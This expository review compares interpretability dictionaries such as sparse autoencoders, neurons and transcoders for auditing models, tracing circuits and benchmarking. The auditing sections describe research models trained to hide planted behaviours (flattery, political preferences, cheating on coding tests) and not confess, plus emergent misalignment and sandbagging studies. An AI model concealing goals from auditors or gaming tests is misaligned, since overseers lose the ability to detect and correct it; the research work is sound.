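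All three successful teams relied on documents that explained the problem in words. These documents helped the SAE users too, because people interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it fires. The training data might never describe a real problem, which would make the latents involved harder to recognise. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help with auditing in principle, but that showing its practical value would take more blind experiments.

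### AuditBench

Human auditors are few, and they can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent that can audit many models repeatedly. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one hidden behaviour each, from a set of 14 that included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They implanted each behaviour by training on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

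The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model. The researchers add one tool at a time, let the agent investigate, and ask for ten guesses. An audit succeeds if any guess is right. They ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools were black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. In these, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned the target's responses. The most successful tool had the target continue raw text outside the chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. White-box tools, which read or change activations, did worse, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The table shows the average for five white-box tools, including the SAE.

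| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | From edited transcripts | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | From edited transcripts | Less than 1 point difference |
| Documents | Training also penalised confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Training also penalised confessions | −3.8 points |

The SAE helped little with any of the four types. Its clearest success was with a model sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the scepticism in one of 16 audits with chat alone, but in eight with the SAE, whose active latents included several about AI governance. Three other tools did better on this model, with 14 or 15 successes each. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activation vectors.

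These results are discouraging for SAEs, but they come from one dictionary used in one way. The agent received a fixed report on 50 prompts, which left out grammar latents and any positions where the latents had no common theme. It couldn't choose a prompt of its own, as the researcher on Team 1 had done. The SAE also came from the original Llama model, so it may have had no latent for something the target learned later.

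### Good evidence that doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model guessed the behaviour from a tool's output alone. In another, a model given the answer judged whether the output contained strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

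Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. When it had to write its own prompts for the target to continue as raw text, it never used the tool in two thirds of the audits. Other tools distracted the agent. Steering the target towards honesty made the target claim to have faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. With this tool, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

In other cases the agent saw the evidence but did not draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE report included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue for someone who already knows about the cheating, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that the agent has to pick out the relevant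 latents from the many in an SAE report without knowing what to look for.

An evaluation that checks only whether a dictionary contains a latent for the hidden problem will therefore overstate the dictionary's value. How much it overstates this also depends on the auditor, since a more capable agent might have connected the latent to the problem.

### Cases from laboratories

Laboratories have also used these methods on misbehaviour that nobody planted directly. A well-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for SAE latents that could produce this effect in GPT-4o. The latent with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, fired on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks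 that ask the model to play a different character. Activating it made the original model answer like a comic villain.

These checks give good reason to accept the label. They also suggest why narrow training has such broad effects, which a list of bad answers would not. But they test only one latent, and do not show whether neurons, principal components or a simple difference of means would have led to the same explanation. The researchers also already knew the model was misbehaving, so their task was easier than an open-ended audit.

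More recent audits at Anthropic have used a method with no fixed list of units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Agents with this tool did better than baselines on an automated auditing test, even without access to the target model's training data. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that the method also revealed that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes appeared during training to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

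The descriptions often contain false claims, so auditors have to check them in other ways. Bazzani and Mossing found that better reconstruction did not always make the method more useful. They tested whether the descriptions revealed information the model recognised but couldn't report, such as the period in which a book was written. Scores on this test rose early in training and then fell, while reconstruction continued to improve. A description can help rebuild a vector just by repeating the text that produced it, which gives an auditor no new information.

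Auditors also need to know when there is nothing to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately underperform, the researchers were "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped. An auditor without the original model for comparison would have had trouble telling a suspicious latent from a false alarm.

### A test that changes only the dictionary

To rank dictionaries for auditing, researchers would have to give the same auditor the same models and change only the dictionary. The candidates should include MLP neurons, principal components and random directions as well as several kinds of SAE. Each should come with the same search tools and time limit. Researchers would score each dictionary by how many hidden problems the auditor finds, how long it takes to find them, and how many false leads the auditor follows. Some models should have no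 planted problem, so researchers can see how often each dictionary leads the auditor to report one anyway.

The same language model should write the descriptions for every dictionary, or the test would partly compare the descriptions instead of the dictionaries. An auditor might skip the crucial latent because the latent is bad or because its description is bad, two faults that Kim and colleagues separate. Only a bad latent is a reason to choose another dictionary.

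AuditBench already has most of what this test needs. Auditing each of its 56 models 16 times would give 896 audits per dictionary. If success rates were near 40%, the difference between two dictionaries would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The real uncertainty would be larger, because repeated audits of one model are not independent and there are only 14 behaviours.

No published study appears to have compared dictionaries on this kind of audit. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) compares ten AI agents on a single dictionary of about 131,000 latents. Its 20 tasks also give the agent a concept to match to a latent, so the agent knows what it is looking for.

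The closest comparison of dictionaries is by Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. They begin with one dictionary shared by four reference models, and fit a linear map that uses it to predict the activations of a new model. They then train a second SAE on whatever the map gets wrong:

residual = new model's activation vector − prediction from the shared dictionary

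The prediction should capture ordinary features and leave the new model's peculiarities in the residual. Wu and Che planted three objectives in Mistral 7B, including promoting an invented dessert brand, and ranked latents by how much more they fired on answers that showed the objective than on ordinary ones. The residual dictionary's best matching latent ranked first, compared with ninth for a crosscoder (a dictionary trained jointly on two models) and twelfth for an ordinary SAE. Suppressing the residual dictionary's top six directions completely stopped the planted behaviour, though it could make the answers generic.

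The difference between first and twelfth place may matter little in practice, since the researcher on Team 1 read almost 200 latents. Wu and Che also had to know each objective to collect the answers that showed it. No auditor took part, so the study didn't measure how long an audit would take or how many false leads an auditor would follow. The residual dictionary leaves out whatever the shared dictionary can predict, so it could miss a flaw that the new model has in common with the reference models.

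## Which dictionary best traces how a computation is done?

A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can answer "Austin". Tracing the computation means finding out whether the model first identifies the state as Texas, and which units carry out that step. On a standard test of this kind of tracing, MLP neurons do about as well as SAE latents. Many researchers had assumed that learned dictionaries were much better than neurons, but much of the difference found earlier came from how they ran the comparison.

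### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a small part of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. Its nodes are units from some dictionary, and its edges show which units influence which others. The same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes.

To test a circuit C, researchers run the model with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average value, which removes what those units would have contributed about the particular input. They then measure a score m, such as how strongly the model prefers the right next word to a wrong one:

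faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the whole model (M) scores 4, the model with all its units fixed at their averages (∅) scores 0.5, and the circuit scores 3.65. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.9.

Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A lower completeness value is better, despite the name. If the model still scores 0.85 when only the circuit's units are fixed, completeness is 0.35/3.5, or 0.1. Researchers need to measure both faithfulness and completeness because a model may do the same job in two places. A circuit that includes only one of those places could be perfectly faithful, but so could the rest of the model, because it still contains the other.

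The whole model always has a faithfulness of 1, so the score means little without the circuit's size. A dictionary is good for tracing if it gives small circuits with high faithfulness, because a reader then has only a few units to interpret at each step of the computation. Comparing circuit sizes also requires comparable units. If each layer's entire activation vector counted as one unit, a few dozen units would reproduce the model exactly without explaining how it does the computation.

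### Which neurons?

The standard test is subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", a model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. Each sentence is paired with one that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The athletes that the managers like".

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ran this test on the small model Pythia-70M. With SAE latents as the units, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The "neurons" in this test were raw coordinates, not MLP neurons in the narrow sense, so the result is weaker evidence against MLP neurons than it first appeared.

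Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to choose the units and 40 others to test the circuit. They compared seven sets of units: MLP neurons, plus raw coordinates and SAE latents for each of the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. At similar faithfulness and completeness, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than those of MLP output coordinates. Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

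The down-projection helps explain why these two choices differ so much. Each coordinate of the MLP output is a weighted sum of thousands of neurons, so a single active neuron can change nearly every coordinate. A computation that uses a few neurons then seems to use most of the output. Arora and colleagues suggest the neurons do better because they form a privileged basis. They also found a few neurons had much higher importance scores than the rest, so a small number could account for most of the effect.

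### How researchers score the units

SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits than MLP neurons, but the gap depended on how researchers estimated each unit's importance. Changing every unit separately and rerunning the model would take too long. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a unit's value by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that value.

This shortcut fails when an effect levels off. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1, and x rises from 0 to 3. The output rises by 1, but the gradient at x = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Integrated gradients, the method in the first comparison, averages the gradient over several points between the start and end values. With ten evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3), the gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the rest. The average gradient is therefore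 0.3, and the estimated effect is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces each nonlinear step with multiplication by a constant that gives the same result on the current input. Here the constant is 1/3, and the estimate is exactly 1. RelP also corrects double counting where a network multiplies two values. If h = g × u, with g = 2 and u = 3, then multiplying each value by its gradient gives 6 for g and 6 for u, or 12 for an output of 6. RelP halves both, so they add up to 6. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study.

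*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared such estimates with the measured effects of changing parts of a model on the IOI task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for the simple gradient shortcut.

When Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAE latents trained on MLP outputs. RelP only slightly improved the circuits built from those latents. However, better scoring may not be enough if researchers test the wrong neurons. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to Pythia-70M in the earlier setup, they still needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half the model's performance, while about 100 latents explained most of it.

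The earlier conclusion against neurons therefore depended on which neurons researchers tested and how they scored them. A circuit comparison ranks each dictionary together with a scoring method, so changing the method can change the ranking.

### From 200 neurons to an explanation

A circuit of 200 neurons, though small for a model with hundreds of thousands, does not yet explain the computation. The test changes only one kind of unit at a time, so attention still runs normally and the neurons don't show how information moves between words. There are also many more connections than neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections as well, they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

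Their study of the Dallas question shows more clearly what someone can learn from neurons. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Those 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as it should if those neurons represent the intermediate step. Changing any group except the one for the general idea of a state changed the model's top answer. The groups matched those that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model by using a learned dictionary.

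This is good evidence that neurons can reveal intermediate steps, although the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and the other 234 may be harder to interpret. Some neurons in the agreement circuits were hard to interpret. One had positive values on the English word "it" and negative values on Russian nouns and pronouns. Another was automatically described as being about "qualities or categories", but its strongest examples were plural nouns in several languages. Equally small circuits can therefore take different amounts of work to understand.

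### Do circuits hold across examples and tasks?

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging scores over many examples, and the result may not describe any single example well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each example's circuit was the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

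They then measured two properties. Consistency is the average share of an individual circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is about whether removing a circuit harms its own task more than others:

specificity gap = fall in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit − average fall from removing the other tasks' circuits

The table gives averages for Gemma 2 2B, the only model on which SAE latents were tested. Components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and the gap is a percentage of the model's original accuracy.

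| Units | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Components recur because there are only 234 of them and most tasks need the same MLP blocks. A circuit of components therefore shows little about how a model does a particular task. Neurons and latents are much more specific, but most of them change from one example to the next. The latents' higher consistency comes mainly from addition, where they scored 41% and the neurons 4%.

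Low consistency isn't always a fault in a dictionary. On the IOI task, removing the latents that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Li and Subramani concluded that these latents represented the sentence template, and that the latents selecting the right name differed between examples. If a dictionary has a separate unit for each name, an accurate circuit for a sentence about Mary should differ from one for a sentence about Anna.

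The effect of the scoring method is more worrying, because two researchers who use the same dictionary but different scoring methods could report mostly different circuits. Li and Subramani found circuits for the same tasks with both RelP and a form of integrated gradients. At the level of neurons, the two circuits for a task shared an average of only 16% of their combined units.

### What counts as one unit?

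The latent circuits in this study had an average of 226 nodes, while the neuron circuits had 2,242 and affected accuracy about as much. Much of this tenfold difference came from the selection procedure. For neurons, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all 239,616 in the model, or about 24,000 per example. For latents, they took the top 10% only of those that changed between the original and the altered input, or between about 1,100 and 3,100. So although 226 latents were enough, fewer than 2,242 neurons might have been enough too.

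The dictionaries also differ in size, with the SAEs having 425,984 latents across all layers. One could penalize units from larger dictionaries more heavily by counting the bits needed to identify each unit, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do. Identifying one latent takes 18.7 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 425,984), and identifying one neuron takes 17.9. A dictionary four times as large would add only two bits per latent, so dictionary size has little effect on the number of bits needed to list a circuit. Arora and colleagues also found that wider SAEs did not give noticeably smaller or larger circuits.

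The SAE error term matters much more. As in editing, researchers add back whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which keeps the model's behaviour unchanged. Marks and colleagues treat this error as a node that a circuit can include. But in Gemma 2 2B this single node contains 2,304 numbers, and nobody knows what they mean. The earlier calculation estimated that sending such an error takes about 14,600 bits for a dictionary that explains 90% of the variance. The same number of bits could send about 550 latents at 26.7 bits each, including 8 bits for each latent's value.

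Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes can't be compared fairly with neurons, so they also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely reduced the circuits' best possible performance, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs reduced it less.

In Arora and colleagues' comparison, SAE circuits could include error nodes, each counted as one unit. This rule favoured SAE latents, because neurons are part of the original model and have no error term, but neurons still matched them. Li and Subramani left the errors in place throughout and did not count them, although the SAEs failed to explain 53% of the variance at one layer. A fairer test would fix the errors at their averages, along with everything else outside the circuit, so that a dictionary gets credit only for what its own units reproduce.

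### Features of the activations or features of the model?

Even a dictionary that reconstructs activation vectors without error may divide them differently from how the model uses them. Researchers fit an SAE or principal components to the vectors at one layer, without looking at what later layers do with them. Critics argue that this finds features of the activations, which describe how the vectors are distributed, rather than features of the model, which are the units it computes with.

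Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each combination, such as "red square", because sparsity favours having one active latent instead of two. But only separate latents for red, blue, square and circle would match what the later layers do. With ten colours and ten shapes, the combinations would take 100 latents instead of 20, and tracing a later step that depends on red would involve ten of them.

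A similar problem arises when several neurons jointly compute one quantity. Suppose three neurons have values ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer adds them with weights 1, 2 and 2. For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 0, 1, 4 and 9, so the network is computing x². The next layer uses only the direction (1, 2, 2). But if those four inputs are equally common, the first principal component of the activations is proportional to about (1, 0.74, 0.33), which gives the most weight to the neuron that the network weights least. The activation vectors alone don't reveal which direction the next layer uses.

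Activation vectors can also preserve patterns in the training text that the model never uses, so a dictionary might have readable units that play no part in the computation.

A unit for a combination, such as red squares, can still be informative. It shows that the model represents that concept, and researchers can add up the effects of all the red combinations to get the effect of red. Using such units is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model represents, but it makes circuits larger and can hide a simple mechanism.

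Another reply is that researchers can change a unit and see whether the output changes. This test would expose patterns that the model doesn't use, but it would not settle whether "red" or "red square" is the right unit, because changing either could affect the output.

The same criticism applies to neurons, since none of the three in the example represents x² alone. But the network actually computes with neurons, so a researcher who starts from them can look up the weights that connect them to the next layer.

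### Using the computation to find the units

A third reply is to include more of the computation when training the dictionary. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE latent is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace through an MLP block. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the block's output from its input, using only a few active latents. Each latent reads one direction from the input and writes another to the output. If an earlier latent has value fᵢ and writes direction dᵢ, and a later latent reads direction rⱼ, the direct contribution of the first to the second is

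fᵢ × (dᵢ · rⱼ)

apart from any rescaling between the layers. This makes the edges of a circuit easy to compute. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, uses a version called a cross-layer transcoder in place of a model's MLP blocks.

Tracing a computation with transcoders need not reduce reconstruction accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs of the same design and similar L0 in an image-generating model. The transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs about as well or slightly better in all six comparisons.

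A transcoder can predict a block's output without computing it in the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 public transcoders and found that many latents had almost the same input and output directions as a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these near-copies often accounted for about half or more of all latent activations.

They then examined how each output of a block responds to a small change in each input. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's responses had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real block's, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron-like latents alone also reached about 0.3, while the other latents alone reached only about 0.05. Most of what the transcoder got right about the local computation therefore came from the neuron-like latents. This test covers only small changes, so the other latents might do better under larger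 ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLP blocks with their most active neurons and a trained linear correction. This changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the blocks' outputs less accurately. Someone choosing by explained variance would therefore have picked the transcoders.

Transcoders were better at isolating specific concepts. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder latent chosen for each phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had other meanings too, and transcoder latents combined neurons into cleaner units for the colour. Neurons may therefore be better for checking what drives an output, and transcoders for naming the concepts involved.

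Parameter decomposition splits up the network's weights instead of its activations. It looks for the simplest set of parts that together make up the network, each ideally responsible for one piece of the computation. In the x² example, the weights (1, 2, 2) are the direction that could not be found from the activations. But a network has far more weights than activations, which makes the search much harder.

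## Can the scores be trusted?

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that their scores can be trusted, but a score can mislead in three ways. A dictionary of random directions might score just as high, in which case a high score isn't evidence that training found anything. The score might not rise as a dictionary gets closer to the network's true features. Or it might vary so much between runs that it can't distinguish two competing dictionaries. Researchers have to test for each problem separately, because a score without one problem can still have the others. For example, the length of a dictionary's file name is perfectly repeatable but unrelated to the dictionary's quality.

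### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some of their parts held at or near random values. They reasoned that if a score reflects what an SAE has learned, an ordinary SAE should easily beat these frozen baselines. They used three:

- Frozen decoder: each latent writes a fixed random direction, and training adjusts everything else.
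- Soft-frozen decoder: each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that determine when latents fire are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from observing how an ordinary SAE trains. After 5% of training, the SAE's explained variance was already 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86, but most of its decoder directions were still near their random starting points.

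The main results are for SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. On automated interpretability, the best baseline scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. On sparse probing (classifying a known concept from a few latents), the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On RAVEL, which tests editing one fact about a city without changing others, they were 0.73 and 0.72. Each baseline score is from whichever baseline did best on that test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The table shows the BatchTopK results separately.

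| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match ordinary SAEs is too strong. They made 30 comparisons for each measure, across three layers in two models. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the two were equal.

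Even so, the baselines did surprisingly well. Guessing would score 0.50 on sparse probing, so the frozen encoder, at 0.64, achieved more than 60% of the ordinary SAE's improvement over guessing. This is partly because sparse probing uses labels to choose the best of a very large number of latents. A typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 to any given target direction, but the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach about 0.09, which can be enough to carry some information about the concept being probed.

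### What the baselines still learn

The frozen decoder is a weak control for sparse probing and automated interpretability, because both scores depend only on when latents fire. The encoder determines that, and this baseline still trains the encoder freely. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed the problem by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but wrote a different latent's direction. This made the SAE useless for editing, and its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. But its interpretability score stayed at 0.79, and its sparse probing score hardly changed (0.857 against 0.858).

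The frozen encoder is a better control for these two scores, and here the studies agree closely. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder scored 0.73 on sparse probing with five latents, against 0.85 for their ordinary SAE. Chanin tested an SAE whose weights were all random, with the firing threshold set to give the usual L0, and found 0.74 against 0.86. Its interpretability score was 0.69, against 0.79 for the original. In Korznikov and colleagues' study, only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. So training the encoder improves both scores, but someone who didn't know that a random encoder can reach 0.74 on sparse probing might think that was a good result.

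For editing, the surprising result comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions are less random than they sound. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, which lets it turn by up to about 37 degrees. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to any given feature, and a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can turn far enough to reach a cosine similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to it. This is far from a perfect match, but it is about 30 times the similarity of a typical random direction.

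Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 to such a feature. The editing score fell only to 0.68, so a small amount of learning is enough to do fairly well on this test. The frozen decoder, whose directions couldn't move at all, scored only 0.55, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary SAE and 0.50 for doing nothing.

The editing results from the other two layers add little evidence. The ordinary SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 in those layers, barely above the score for doing nothing. The baselines came close to the ordinary SAEs' scores only because none of the SAEs could edit selectively.

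### SAEs for random transformers

Researchers can also randomise the model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. In one version they randomised every weight, removing everything the model had learned about language. The latents often had interpretability scores similar to those from the trained model. The scores overlapped for the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), but the gap was wider for the smallest.

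The likely reason is that a random network still treats each token consistently. If every "Tuesday" enters the network as the same vector, an SAE can learn a latent that fires on "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" predicts that latent very well. When the researchers replaced each occurrence of every token with fresh noise, scores fell to roughly chance.

They also measured how widely each latent's activation spreads across different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, its entropy is

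H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it generally stayed low. Latents trained on fresh noise also had high entropy, so entropy alone does not measure quality. But an accurate description is better evidence of something learned when the latent also fires on many different tokens.

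The result shows that a high average interpretability score is not enough to establish that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The descriptions could still be correct. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network performs a simple computation, which includes preserving the structure of its input, and an SAE might describe that computation faithfully.

Random models are easier to distinguish from trained ones when the test needs information that the model has to work out. Shi and colleagues discuss SAEs trained on a transformer that reads chess moves. Researchers scored how well single latents could classify properties of the board, which don't appear directly in the moves. The best SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on a random transformer. When the researchers used latents to reconstruct the whole board, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01.

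### Are the scores at fault, or the SAEs?

If random and trained dictionaries get similar scores, the scores can't be evidence that training found the right directions. Training may still have found them, because the test might be too easy to reveal a difference. A harder test is needed to find out.

The IOI editing test by Makelov and colleagues is harder in this sense, because it did separate ordinary SAEs trained on IOI prompts from ones with frozen decoders. It allowed only a few changes to the latents, whereas RAVEL's learned mask can swap many at once, and many inaccurate directions can together produce an edit that a few could not. The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because the frozen decoders in the IOI test had completely fixed random directions, and completely fixed directions also did badly on RAVEL. Makelov and colleagues did not try a soft-frozen decoder.

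A different kind of task also distinguishes learned dictionaries from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tests whether activations can be used to match corresponding symbols, for example in knowledge graphs and libraries of formal mathematics. A random dictionary with the same width and sparsity as the SAE did worse than the original activation vectors in every comparison, even when rarely active latents were given extra weight, so having many sparse units is not enough for this task.

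Whether the near-equal scores count against the SAE depends on why someone is using RAVEL. If RAVEL is used as a proxy for a dictionary's general quality, the soft-frozen result is a reason to distrust RAVEL. But if someone wants to edit facts about cities, RAVEL measures that use directly, and the result counts against the SAE because letting its decoder directions move freely brought no benefit.

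The IOI test gives stronger evidence against the SAEs trained on web text, which did no better on it than the frozen ones. The test was sensitive enough to detect the benefit of learned directions, so insensitivity can't explain this result. But the frozen SAEs had the advantage of being trained on IOI prompts.

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure separately. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so most groups that train SAEs have enough compute to do this.

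### Recovering known features

Frozen baselines can't show whether a dictionary has found the true features, because nobody knows what those are in a real model. In synthetic data, researchers choose the features themselves. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, and generated each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

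When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as they probably are in language. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, and nearly all of those were among the most common.

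The uneven frequencies help explain how so few features can account for so much variance. In the study's distribution, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. So if TopK recovered roughly the most common features, its directions covered nearly all feature activity, while the other designs' directions covered about half. Explained variance was still about the same for all four designs.

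This test is hard. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1, so 20 active features add noise of about 0.1 × √20 = 0.45 to the reading along any other direction. An active feature reads about 1, and around 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would also read 1 or more by chance. An encoder that simply took a reading along each true direction would therefore have trouble picking out the 20 active features. But TopK succeeds when the features are equally common, so an SAE can find the directions despite this noise, and the difficulty of the data doesn't fully explain the other designs' poor results.

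TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models. When Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on real activations, the frozen versions again nearly matched the ordinary ones.

### Do the scores track true features?

Chanin used SynthSAEBench, a synthetic model with 16,384 known features, to check whether SAEs that recover more features get higher benchmark scores. Its features are meant to resemble those of a language model more closely than the features in the synthetic test above. Most of them form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Their frequencies also vary widely, with a few common features and many rare ones.

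Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, and scored each against the known features. The main measure of true quality pairs the decoder directions one-to-one with true directions and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. Chanin then built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests and compared the SAEs' rankings. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this check can't include them.

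Sparse probing scores tracked true quality fairly well when the task was to detect one of the more common features, with a rank correlation between 0.49 and 0.76 depending on how many latents the probe used. With 16 latents, however, probing was too easy a test to distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. Almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

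TPP switches off the latents for one concept and checks whether other concepts remain intact. At its standard setting of ten latents, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality, so they gave no information about which SAEs had learned better directions.

SCR tests whether switching off latents can remove a misleading clue from a classifier. Its correlation was 0.65 with ten latents switched off and −0.64 with 500. Chanin also included a perfect dictionary, made from the 4,096 most common true directions with exactly the right activations. Even with ten latents switched off, this dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR.

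Switching off a fixed number of latents may be part of the problem. In a perfect dictionary, one latent can represent the whole misleading clue. Switching off ten latents then removes the clue along with nine other features, some of which the classifier might need. A worse dictionary might spread the clue over all ten latents, so switching them off would remove less useful information. This would also explain why SCR's correlation became negative when it switched off hundreds of latents.

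These correlations also depend on the synthetic data. At the ten-latent setting, SCR's correlation with true quality was −0.10 in one variant where features were active 50% more often, and 0.90 in another where their strengths varied more. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, so both are imprecise, but a test this sensitive to ordinary properties of the data is risky to use on a language model whose properties are unknown.

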